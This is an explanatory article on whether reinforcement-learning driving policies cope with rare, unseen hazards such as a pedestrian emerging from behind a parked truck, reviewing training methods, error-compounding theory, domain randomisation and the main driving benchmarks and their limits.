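# Reinforcement learning and unseen edge cases in autonomous driving: the evidence for and against robustness

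## What is an unseen edge case for a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In autonomous driving, the program is a policy, a function that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action such as braking or steering. Most of the trial and error happens in simulators, where crashes do no harm. Researchers and companies often claim that the resulting policies can handle situations that did not occur in training. The situations that matter most for safety are rare. For example, a pedestrian on a city street might walk out from in front of a parked truck into the path of a car approaching at normal speed. The truck hides the pedestrian for nearly the whole approach, so the car has very little time to respond.

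### The truck and the pedestrian as a learning problem

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built this event in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The state is the full condition of the street at one moment, including where the car, the truck and the pedestrian are and how each is moving. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy, which here is 39 numbers: 36 distances from a laser scanner, one for each 10-degree slice around the car, plus the car's speed, the distance to its goal and the goal's direction. While the pedestrian stands behind the truck, the observation leaves them out. Even when they step past the bumper, only one number may change, because a 10-degree slice is about 2.6 metres wide at 15 metres. A single scan also doesn't show which way the pedestrian is walking.

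Every half second the policy picks one of nine actions: brake, hold speed or accelerate, each combined with going left, keeping the lane or going right. The reward is −10 for a collision and +5 for reaching the goal, with up to 0.1 per step for speed and a small deduction for steering. The return is the sum of these rewards over the drive, and designers usually discount later rewards a little. RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

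Some arithmetic on this reward is instructive. Suppose the goal lies ten seconds ahead at full speed and each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before (an illustrative figure). Driving on along a clear road is then worth about 5.9 points. Standing still for four seconds first brings about 5.5, and an immediate collision brings −10. With the pedestrian in view, braking wins easily. But if training never included a hidden pedestrian, every cautious pause beside a truck cost the policy almost half a point and earned nothing. Even with the event in training, pausing at every truck pays only if more than about one truck in 35 hides somebody. (Slowing down gently would cost less and pay sooner.)

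Many driving policies learn through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that state. It then makes better-than-average actions more probable and the others less so, passing over the same batch several times before collecting a new one. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO takes the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where ε is, say, 0.2. If braking beside the truck had a probability of 10 per cent and went well, raising that probability above 12 per cent would not increase the objective further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman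 and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. PPO is still used for driving, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows PPO planners through 100 billion steps of training. An event that appears in no batch affects none of these updates, so the policy's response to it depends on what it learned from other inputs.

### Imitation, and what reaches the policy

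The main alternative to RL is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for RL in driving, lists the known weaknesses of imitation learning, including distribution shift and the imitation gap. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. It occurs when small errors carry the car into positions that no recorded driver was in. The imitation gap arises because human drivers act on information the policy lacks, such as sound. If a driver slows because she hears a child shouting behind a truck, the recording shows her slowing for no visible reason. RL can train on an event without a recorded human response, as long as it has a reward and a simulator that contains the event.

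Developers often combine imitation learning with RL. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes RL as most useful for refining a policy that has already learned to drive from human demonstrations. An "RL-trained" camera model has therefore often been trained by imitation first, and either stage may have contributed to a good result on a rare event.

Policies also differ in their inputs. An object-level policy receives a map and the positions and speeds of surrounding objects, which assumes that another system has solved perception. An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Charraut and colleagues note that RL alone has struggled to train the large networks that perception requires. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trained an object-level teacher by self-play (RL in which copies of the policy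 control the other vehicles), then had a camera-based student learn from the teacher. The student passed a driving score of 60 in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than direct RL from pixels.

If a simulator gives the policy every object's position, the policy also receives the position of the pedestrian behind the truck, and the test no longer includes the hazard. Some simulators, such as V-Max, can let vehicles block the view of one another. A paper reporting success on "occluded pedestrians" with an object-level policy therefore has to state whether the policy received the positions of hidden objects.

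### Edge cases, perceptual and behavioural

Jeremy Carlson, who leads autonomous driving research at the analyst firm S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew in 2026 that edge cases are odd examples one is "not likely to encounter in regular driving" but must still manage safely. A useful definition is a rare situation that ordinary driving behaviour does not resolve safely. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. This is rare, but it does not meet the definition unless the car's sensors misread the ball, because the car can pass without trouble by keeping its lane. Waymo's robotaxis have had problems around school buses, but Tech Brew points out that many people in the field consider such encounters too common to count as edge cases.

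The disco ball is a perceptual case, in which the sensors or vision software may mistake one object for another. Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues (2024) include a pedestrian wearing a STOP-sign T-shirt in *3CSim*, a collection of 32 rare events for CARLA, and report that Waymo taxis have stopped for such a shirt. In a behavioural case, the vehicle correctly perceives a familiar object, but the object does something unexpected, like a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street. Olson considers general-purpose vision software fairly good at handling perceptual cases and thinks behavioural cases are harder. The pedestrian at the truck is a behavioural case. Čávojský and colleagues would classify it more narrowly, since they place a worker running out from behind a parked van among events that give some visible warning. An object-level policy never faces perceptual cases, so its results are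 evidence only about behavioural cases.

A driving policy may perceive a hazard correctly and still fail to respond to it. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent driving models on images of real recorded scenes with pedestrians and stationary cars inserted into the vehicle's path. The objects were easy to see, and an ordinary detector found them in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera images. Two of the models, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, write out their reasoning before planning. For inserted pedestrians, they mostly wrote that the vehicle should slow or stop, but then mostly produced plans that did not brake hard enough. The best result among the six models as released was 62 per cent unsafe plans, from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead.

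That was an open-loop test, in which the model receives a recorded moment and returns a plan for the next few seconds, and the evaluators score the plan without executing it. In a closed-loop test, the simulator executes each action, so if the car brakes late, it is closer to the pedestrian at the next step. Open-loop testing isolates the reaction to one moment, but it cannot show whether the car would have braked half a second later, a limitation that Theodoridis and colleagues acknowledge. Closed-loop testing captures both late recoveries and errors that build up. However, it needs simulated road users, and these often run on log replay, which repeats recorded human movements without reacting to the tested vehicle, so a replayed pedestrian will walk into a car that has stopped in the way.

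### Three degrees of "unseen"

Most disputes about robustness depend on what was new to the policy in the test, and papers use "unseen" to mean at least three things.

The mildest kind of unseen edge case is a new scene drawn from familiar conditions. For example, a policy that has practised with pedestrians emerging from behind trucks might be tested with the truck ten metres further on and the pedestrian walking faster. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure, which is to train on everything a scenario generator can produce except some randomly chosen samples kept for the test. They hold that this tests generalisation only "in a weak sense", since it mainly rules out memorising.

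A new setting changes the map, the traffic or the weather. For example, a policy trained on wide, dry streets might meet the same truck and pedestrian in a narrow lane in the rain. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), policies trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, were tested on two outside benchmarks, where their failures included ignoring stop signs and relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. *Pictura* (2026) distinguishes "in-domain" tests, which use newly generated scenarios on the training maps, from "zero-shot" tests, which use layouts taken from real streets. Zero-shot means only that the policy had no training on that benchmark's data, so a zero-shot test can consist entirely of uneventful driving.

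A new kind of event is one whose type never occurred in training, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle when no one had done so in training. Hu and colleagues chose their truck scenario because the policy had met no similar event, and their baseline RL policy hit the pedestrian in its first encounters. Similar collisions still occurred after extended practice, so training on an event does not guarantee that a policy will handle it.

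The boundary of this last category is debatable. Suppose training included parked trucks and crossing pedestrians but never a pedestrian crossing in front of a parked truck. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, meaning that each factor takes a familiar value and only the combination is new. Critics and developers can reasonably disagree about whether such an event counts as new, and the only remedy is for a paper to say what the training contained.

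### The generalisation gap, and what an average hides

Kirk and colleagues give the standard measure of how well a policy π carries over:

gap(π) = expected return of π over training situations − expected return of π over test situations

A small gap between training and test performance can be misleading. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it drives equally badly everywhere, and an easier test set shrinks the gap without improving the policy. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting test performance alongside the gap.

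A policy can perform almost as well on unseen scenarios as on its training scenarios and still fail often. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with recorded Waymo traffic, a policy trained with soft actor-critic, another standard RL algorithm, succeeded in 73.9 per cent of the normal training scenarios and 71.0 per cent of the held-out ones. In hostile versions, where other vehicles cut in and left less room, the figures were 51.7 and 46.8 per cent. The gaps, measured here in success rates rather than returns, were only 2.9 and 4.9 points, but the policy collided in 43.8 per cent of the hostile test scenarios.

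Averages can hide more than that when the dangerous type is rare. The following figures are invented.

| Situation | Drives | Policy A succeeds | Policy B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary following and turning | 9,000 | 8,990 | 8,960 |
| Busy junctions and merges | 990 | 970 | 960 |
| Pedestrian from behind a truck | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| All drives | 10,000 | 9,960 (99.6%) | 9,929 (99.3%) |

Policy A has the higher average score even though it hits every pedestrian. The gap between its training and test scores would be zero if training had the same mix of drives and the same results. Removing the pedestrian drives from the test would raise its score by only a tenth of a point, which would be easy to miss.

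ReCogDrive, a camera-based model in Theodoridis and colleagues' study, was trained by imitation and then by RL, which raised its benchmark score on ordinary driving from 86.5 to 90.8. The researchers also measured how much safer the model's low-speed plans became when it could see a pedestrian standing in its lane two seconds ahead. The benefit was 1.36 percentage points before the RL stage and 0.62 after it. Both figures are so close to zero that the drop means little, but the benchmark score rose even though the model hardly reacted to the pedestrian.

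### The claim in its weak and strong forms

The weak form of the claim that RL handles edge cases is that trained policies can deal with new samples of familiar difficulty, such as another truck, pedestrian or street corner. The strong form is that they can also deal with kinds of event they have never encountered. Advocates often word the claim so that it could mean either. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. They call its robustness unprecedented, with an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents, and stress that it outperformed earlier systems on recorded real-world scenarios without human data in training. Human traffic was a new setting for the policy, but the average does not show whether the scenarios included any new kind of event. Carlson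 comes closer to the strong form when he tells Tech Brew that end-to-end AI lets vehicles work through scenarios they have never seen.

Olson makes a good argument for wanting the strong form, which is that rare situations vary so much that a developer who tries to collect them all will keep finding new ones. But no training method can achieve it in general. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct problems in which nothing learned in training helps with the test, so any success depends on something the old and new situations share. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that in driving this may be the required response, because hazards are open-ended but call for only a few behaviours, such as emergency braking. A policy could then respond to its first hidden pedestrian with a behaviour it had already practised for other reasons. It would still have to connect the unfamiliar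 sight with that behaviour, and the Alpamayo models mostly failed at this step, describing the hazard correctly and then driving on.

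## Why might trial and error prepare a policy for situations it has not met?

The best argument for RL as preparation for the unexpected is that trial and error gives a policy practice at braking hard and getting out of awkward positions. A policy needs some of this practice to brake for its first hidden pedestrian. Recordings of human driving contain little of it, because competent drivers rarely get into trouble. A policy that learns by trial and error gets into trouble constantly, at least early in training, and learns from the reward which ways out work. Part of this argument can be stated mathematically.

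### How small errors compound

Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action once in 1,000 steps. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 200 steps, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 18 per cent. One mistake may move the car only half a metre towards the kerb, but distribution shift then makes the next mistake more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let e be the imitator's probability of error per step in the situations that the expert encounters, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Using an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell, they give:

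imitator's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²e

With e = 0.001 and T = 200, the extra cost could reach 40 out of a possible 200. T is squared because a drive has Te = 0.2 mistakes on average, and each can spoil up to T steps. If the first mistake spoiled every step from then on, the average extra cost would be about 19.

The bound changes for a learner that trains in the situations its own driving leads to. If e is now the error rate in those situations, then:

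learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTe

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover at a cost of 5, the extra cost is at most 1. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 40 again.

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

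The linear bound therefore applies to imitation learning with an expert available during training. RL shares the useful part of this setup, since the policy trains on situations that its own actions led to. But it has no expert to supply the right action and has to discover it through reward, and the proof doesn't cover learning from reward.

The role of u also matters a great deal for rare, dangerous events. A good driver can correct a drift towards the kerb. They can also slow down if they are approaching a parked truck slightly too fast, but once a pedestrian steps out within the car's stopping distance, even an expert can't prevent the collision. So the theoretical advantage is largest while a mistake can still be corrected, and it disappears once a collision is unavoidable.

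Both formulas are upper bounds, so neither predicts how a particular policy will drive. Later theory has also made the comparison less one-sided. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behaviour cloning, the plain form of imitation that fits a policy to recorded actions. They used a logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the policy uses one set of parameters at every step, as driving networks normally do, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows at most in proportion to T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen with longer runs once they had adjusted the reward for length.

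That proof assumes the network could in principle reproduce the expert exactly, but the imitation gap can make this impossible. Human drivers also vary in what they do, and Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth can return when the expert's actions vary, unless mistakes are recoverable.

Other results are less favourable to imitation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in error in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training, so the limit applies to DAgger as well as plain imitation. For continuous control, where actions such as steering vary smoothly, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors can grow exponentially and that changing the learning procedure can't prevent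 this. One of the remedies it proposes is exploratory data, gathered away from the expert's usual path.

### Near-misses and recoveries

An RL policy collects exploratory data by failing. The same reasoning motivates hybrid methods such as Waymo's, which adds RL to imitation learning, and RAD, which uses RL to train a camera-based policy in photorealistic reconstructions of streets.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, by Luke Rowe and colleagues, tests the idea on a camera-based model. Its object-level teacher trained for 25 billion steps on about 335,000 twenty-second scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving. The training method follows Gigaflow, a self-play system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. Copies of the teacher drove most of the vehicles, and each copy had its own reward weights, which the policy received as an input. This reward conditioning lets one network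 drive in many styles. The weight on collisions ranged from 0 to 3, so some simulated drivers had very little reason to avoid a crash.

Two further details of the training exposed the teacher to difficult situations more often. Any vehicle that crashed, left the road or ran a red light stopped where it was and became an obstacle for the others. PPO also sampled stretches of driving more often when their estimated advantage was large, whether positive or negative, because most simulated driving is routine and the policy learns little from it.

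The student then learned through a self-play version of DAgger. It drove the vehicles in a simplified world where cars and pedestrians appear as plain boxes. The simulator made copies of the situations it reached, the teacher drove for four seconds in each copy, and the student learned to match the teacher's path. After 150 million steps, Rowe and colleagues froze the part of the network that plans and retrained only the part that processes images, using real photographs paired with box-world pictures of the same scenes. They used RL to train only the teacher, so the student imitates an RL policy.

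One of their tests starts the car near the edge of the road, where it must turn slowly and carefully to stay on. The self-play student slows down and steers back into its lane. A student of the same design, trained by behaviour cloning, steers too little and drifts off the road. The researchers explain that self-play often visits such positions, which human logs rarely contain. The comparison illustrates the mechanism well, but it is a single example without a success rate.

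The table gives scores on two benchmarks for the stronger version of the self-play student and for the same network design trained by imitation. Higher scores are better. NAVSIM-v2 scores short plans, first from positions in real recordings and then from artificially displaced positions. HUGSIM is a closed-loop test in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, with four tiers of increasingly hostile traffic.

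| Test | Imitation | Self-play student |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v2, recorded positions | 80.9 | 77.8 |
| NAVSIM-v2, displaced positions | 59.4 | 63.5 |
| NAVSIM-v2, combined | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| HUGSIM, easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| HUGSIM, medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| HUGSIM, hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| HUGSIM, extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| HUGSIM, average | 35.7 | 38.5 |

On NAVSIM-v2, the self-play student does slightly worse than the imitator from recorded positions and better from displaced ones, as one would expect if its advantage lies in recovery. A simpler version of the network, which proposes only one path, shows the same pattern, losing 4.3 points from recorded positions and gaining 7.1 from displaced ones. NAVSIM-v2 draws on the same body of recorded driving as the training scenes, so the main novelty in this test was the car's position.

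HUGSIM was a less familiar setting because its streets come from four other datasets, and its results are harder to interpret. Nearly all of the self-play student's advantage comes from the medium tier. In the extreme tier, where other vehicles try hardest to cause a collision, it scores 10.9 points below the imitator. After examining these drives, Rowe and colleagues concluded that the imitator tends to drive fast and so outruns its attackers, while the student yields to them and gets stuck. Across the whole benchmark, the student's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 metres per second, against 5.27 for the imitator, which is a real safety benefit. Still, the extreme tier is the closest this study comes to testing edge cases, and the student's practice with reckless drivers did not produce a better score there.

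Rowe and colleagues trained the simpler network in three ways and tested each version on HUGSIM. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6. Ordinary DAgger, in which the student controls one car, scored 30.1, and self-play DAgger scored 33.2. Most of the improvement therefore came with training on states the student itself had reached, which is consistent with the compounding-error argument. Adding other learners raised the score by about three more points.

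Imitation-trained policies can also gain recovery experience in other ways, however. When the imitation-trained network also learned from SimScale, a collection of simulated scenes that includes recoveries, its combined NAVSIM-v2 score rose to 54.7, above the self-play student's 50.1. It also scored slightly higher from displaced positions, at 64.6 to the student's 63.5. Rowe and colleagues object that SimScale selects paths that score well on the benchmark's measure, an advantage their teacher did not have. That is a fair objection to the ranking, but the result still indicates that adding data with recoveries can give an imitation-trained policy some of RL's coverage.

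*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, also uses an RL teacher, but its camera-based student learns from recorded frames alone and never drives during training. The student nevertheless scored 39.4 on HUGSIM, and 46.6 with SimScale data, against 38.5 for the student that practised in self-play. This doesn't refute the compounding-error argument, because the two systems differ in too many ways, including the size of their vision networks. It does show that a student can do well without encountering the situations its own mistakes lead to, if its teacher has encountered them. In the extreme tier, neither version of Xiaomi's student reached the 32.5 that Rowe and colleagues measured for plain imitation.

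Xiaomi's engineers also compared learning from human paths with learning from an RL teacher's paths, on an earlier version of NAVSIM. A student that copied human paths scored 93.92, and one that copied the RL teacher's paths scored 93.61. Learning from the teacher gave the better result, 94.41, only when the engineers had it drive to alternative destinations from the same starting points. A trained policy can generate many journeys for each scene, while a recording contains only one. The differences are small, but in this experiment the benefit came from the added variety, and the RL teacher's driving on the recorded route was no better to learn from than a human's.

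### Variety in the simulator

Developers can also vary details of the simulator itself during training, so that the policy can't depend on any particular setting. This is called domain randomisation. For the truck and the pedestrian, a developer might vary the truck's length, the grip of the tyres, the noise in the laser scanner and the pedestrian's walking speed. If the real street falls within these ranges, the scene is new but the policy has trained on similar conditions.

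*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to the roboticist Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that simulator features with no basis in reality be randomised completely, and the rest slightly. In the best-known demonstration, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a vision network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real objects it was accurate to 1.5 centimetres, even with distracting items and partial occlusion. This was a perception task on a table, so it supports the principle but provides little evidence about how a car will respond to other road users.

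In RL, the usual aim is to maximise the policy's average return over all the randomised simulators, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains:

maximise the average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

Here ξ stands for one set of simulator settings and J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π under them. An average gives little weight to rare but dangerous settings. Randomising the truck's length, for example, does not make a cautious pause beside it more worthwhile. To do that, the developer also has to make the hidden pedestrian appear more often or penalise the collision more heavily.

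Procedural generation extends the same approach to the road layout. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator that assembles maps from seven types of road block, including curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions. The program picks a type at random, gives it random dimensions and joins it to an open end of the existing road, discarding any block that would overlap it. It repeats this until the map has the required number of blocks.

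The follow-up study, *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), measured how the number of training maps affects driving on maps held out for testing. The policies received simulated laser distances and directions to checkpoints, and the surrounding cars used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple car-following formula. The researchers trained policies with PPO and soft actor-critic, repeating each experiment five times. Policies trained on one map did far better on that map than on new ones. As the number of training maps grew, success on new maps kept rising, and crashes and departures from the road fell sharply. With enough maps, test performance matched training performance.

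The policy had learned something about curves and junctions that it could use on layouts it had never driven, which is strong evidence for the weak form of the robustness claim. But the test maps came from the same generator as the training maps, with the same kinds of block and traffic. The 2020 study had already found that a policy can overfit to traffic density, so varying the roads alone isn't enough.

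*MetaDrive* then used real traffic cases recorded by Waymo, 1,000 for training and 100 others for testing. Policies did better on the test cases when they were trained on more of the real cases, but not when they were trained on more generated maps. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between generated and real scenes. The traffic differed as well as the roads, since the cars in the Waymo cases replayed recorded movements. In a third experiment, they kept the training set at 100 cases and varied the share of real ones. The larger that share, the better the policies did on real test cases. In these experiments, adding variety to the training set helped only when it resembled the variety in the test.

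Developers still rely on randomisation when they move a policy onto the road. Xiaomi trained its object-level policy with extensive domain randomisation and mixed in recorded output from the cars' own perception system, including its errors, before testing the policy on a small fleet. *DriveZero* describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road, which shows that the policy can operate in real traffic but does not measure how it handles rare events.

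### What the simulator can't produce

Exploration covers only the events that the simulator can produce and the outcomes that the reward can score. The box world of *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* contains vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, simple obstacles, lane markings and traffic lights. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that it can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. Its pedestrians and cyclists also replay recorded movements, so a policy-driven car may meet a pedestrian at a moment when no recorded car did, but the pedestrian will always follow a recorded path.

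Another difficulty with this kind of training is that the object-level teacher may brake for a pedestrian behind a truck whom the camera-based student can't see. The imitation gap then returns between teacher and student, and Rowe and colleagues concede that the student may have no way to recover the missing information.

A flooded street illustrates both limits. A simulator without water gives the policy no experience of floods, even over billions of training steps. Adding only the appearance of water would not be enough either. The teacher's reward includes penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres, along with small rewards for speed and progress. Under these rules, a car would receive no penalty for driving into a flooded underpass, but would miss the reward for reaching its goal if it stopped at the edge. The developer would have to anticipate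 floods and either simulate what deep water does to a car or add a penalty for entering it.

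## What do the test scenarios measure?

Test builders face the same limit as builders of training simulators. A flooded underpass appears in a benchmark only if somebody recorded one or thought to include one. Test builders get their scenes by sampling ordinary recorded driving, writing hazards by hand, searching recordings for difficult moments, or having an algorithm alter ordinary scenes until something goes wrong.

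### How the tests are built

The most widely used test based on recorded driving is Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes from nuPlan's 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. The simulator puts the tested car where the recorded car began and lets the policy drive it, while the other vehicles either repeat the recording or follow the IDM formula. Waymo's simulator, Waymax, does the same with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 570 hours of driving in six US cities. A policy trained on synthetic roads faces a new setting in these tests, while one trained on other recordings from the same dataset faces only new scenes. The scenes were not chosen for danger, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes Val14 as mostly basic driving.

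Hand-written tests begin with a list of hazards. Many routes in the CARLA simulator use hazards from the US road safety agency's pre-crash typology, a catalogue of situations that commonly come before a collision, such as a leading car braking hard or a driver running a red light. Each situation is rare on any one drive, but it is a well-known type of hazard. interPlan, also hand-written, adds 80 designed scenes in eight categories to the nuPlan benchmark.

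The 32 events in 3CSim are unusual. A suitcase falls off a car roof, a shopping trolley rolls downhill into the lane, fire engines block the exit of a roundabout, and a billboard for a party shows a traffic light. The tester can replay an event exactly or change its timing, the traffic density and the weather, which has nine presets. Under the simplest scoring rule, a car passes if it hits nothing. A stricter version counts hitting a person as worse than hitting a small sign. The simple rule can miss mistakes in the billboard events, because a car that stops dead in moving traffic for a picture of a STOP sign may still pass. Čávojský and colleagues report no policy's results on these events, so their paper provides edge cases but no evidence about how RL policies handle them.

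Several test sets consist of difficult scenes selected from driving recordings. Test14-Hard takes the 20 hardest nuPlan scenes of each type. Interactive1k, part of the BehaviorBench benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, takes 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. Waymo's end-to-end driving set is for camera-based models and covers construction zones, debris and special vehicles in 12 US cities. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar set, KITScenes LongTail. It contains 1,000 scenes with road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and overtaking above 100 kilometres an hour, selected from recordings made over two years in and around Karlsruhe and other places in south-west Germany.

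Whether a scenario counts as rare in KITScenes depends partly on an older dataset, nuScenes. About 88 per cent of nuScenes scenes take place in daylight, so night driving counts as long-tail, although few people would call it an edge case. KITScenes also includes some ordinary junctions, which Wagner and colleagues use to test whether models follow instructions.

In adversarial tests, an algorithm changes the paths of other vehicles to try to cause a crash. V-Max, for example, uses a generator called ReGentS, which starts from real recordings. Hu and colleagues' hostile Waymo scenes and the upper tiers of HUGSIM are also adversarial. These algorithms can make a car cut in at the worst moment, but they can't add a flood or a fallen ladder to a scene. If the algorithm attacks each policy separately, the policies face different scenes, and their collision rates aren't comparable. To compare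 them, the tester has to generate the scenes once and use the same ones for every policy.

The table lists the main tests. The last column gives the highest degree of "unseen" each can test, assuming the policy's training excluded the relevant material.

| Test | Size | Length | Other road users | Scoring | Highest degree of "unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14 | 1,118 scenes | 15 s | Log replay or IDM | Safety conditions multiplied by an average for progress, comfort and similar qualities | New setting |
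| Waymax on Waymo recordings | Drawn from over 570 hours | About 9 s | Log replay or IDM | Separate rates for collisions, leaving the road and progress | New setting |
| CARLA routes (Bench2Drive version) | 220 routes, 44 scenario types | Varies by route | Scripted hazards and rule-based traffic | Share of route completed, reduced for each infraction | New kind of event |
| interPlan | 80 scenes, 8 categories | Short scene | IDM, with cautious and assertive versions | As Val14 | New kind of event |
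| 3CSim | 32 events, 9 weather presets | Set by the tester | Scripted | Pass or fail on collisions, or collisions weighted by severity | New kind of event |
| Test14-Hard | 20 scenes per type, roughly 280 | 15 s | As Val14 | As Val14 | New setting |
| Interactive1k | 1,000 scenes | About 9 s | IDM, log replay or learned drivers; pedestrians always replay | Zero for a crash or an unreached goal, otherwise driving quality | New setting, including unfamiliar drivers |
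| Waymo end-to-end set | About 4,000 segments | 5 s plan | Open-loop, no reactions | Closeness to paths that human raters scored | New kind of event |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenes | 9 s, of which 5 s planned | Open-loop, no reactions | 0 to 10, by similarity to reference paths | New kind of event |
| Adversarial scenes (such as ReGentS) | As many as the tester generates | That of the original recording | An algorithm steers other vehicles towards a crash | Usually collision rate | New setting, sometimes a new kind of manoeuvre |

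PufferDrive, the simulator that BehaviorBench uses, and nuPlan both give the policy the position of every nearby object, including hidden ones. Neither can test how a policy handles an unseen pedestrian behind a parked truck. Waymax and V-Max can hide objects from the policy that the car's sensors couldn't detect.

### Traffic that follows a formula

The Intelligent Driver Model appears in many of these tests, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. It decides only how hard a car accelerates or brakes:

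dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed and dv/dt its acceleration. The values that follow are the ones BehaviorBench uses. The factor a is the upper limit on the car's acceleration, 1 metre per second squared. The 1 inside the bracket represents full acceleration on an empty road, and the other two terms reduce it.

The term (v/v₀)^δ limits the car to its target speed v₀ of 15 metres per second. With δ set to 4, it reduces the acceleration by a sixteenth at half the target speed and to zero at the target speed.

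The term (s*/s)² compares the desired gap to the vehicle ahead, s*, with the actual gap, s. The desired gap is a minimum s₀ of 1 metre plus the distance the car covers in T = 1.5 seconds, with more room added if the car is closing on the one ahead. This extra room depends on the closing speed, Δv, and a comfortable braking rate, b, of 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose an IDM car is following another at 10 metres per second. Its desired gap is 16 metres, but it settles at about 17.9 metres, where the terms in the bracket cancel. The tested car then cuts in 12 metres ahead of it at the same speed. The formula gives 1 − 0.20 − 1.78, so the IDM car brakes at about 1 metre per second squared and lets the tested car in.

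A simulated car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives way every time another car merges in front of it. The model's formula has no random element and depends only on the car's own speed and the vehicle in front. A human driver might close the gap out of annoyance, or fail to notice the merging car while looking at a phone. The IDM car's steering is also predictable, because it keeps to the centre of its lane. A policy trained and tested in such traffic can score well by learning that the car behind will always give way. interPlan includes cautious and assertive drivers, but they use the same IDM formula with different settings.

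One clear advantage of IDM traffic over log replay is that its cars can brake when another car cuts in. A replayed car would keep to its recorded speed and hit that car from behind.

### How a simple planner does well on Val14

PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, drives by rules alone and can't change lanes. At each step it assumes that all nearby road users will keep their present speed and direction for four seconds. It then uses the IDM formula to plan 15 ways to follow the lane at different target speeds, checks each for collisions, rule-breaking, progress and comfort, and carries out the best one.

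*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that, with these 15 proposals, this kind of planner clearly beats several learned planners on Val14, including PlanTF, DTPP and the RL-trained CaRL. PDM-Closed scored 92.1 out of 100 there, so a policy can score above 90 without considering how other drivers might respond to it. A high score is good evidence that a policy can keep to its lane and avoid collisions in orderly traffic, but very weak evidence that it can merge, negotiate or handle any edge case.

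One might object that PDM-Closed has a home advantage, because the traffic it met follows the same formula as its own proposals. That probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. interPlan's traffic follows the formula too, and PDM-Closed scored only 41.7 there. Most of Val14's ease must come from its scenes. (Small differences on interPlan mean little, since one of its 80 scenes is worth 1.25 points. A PPO policy scored 42.1, which is ahead by a third of a scene.)

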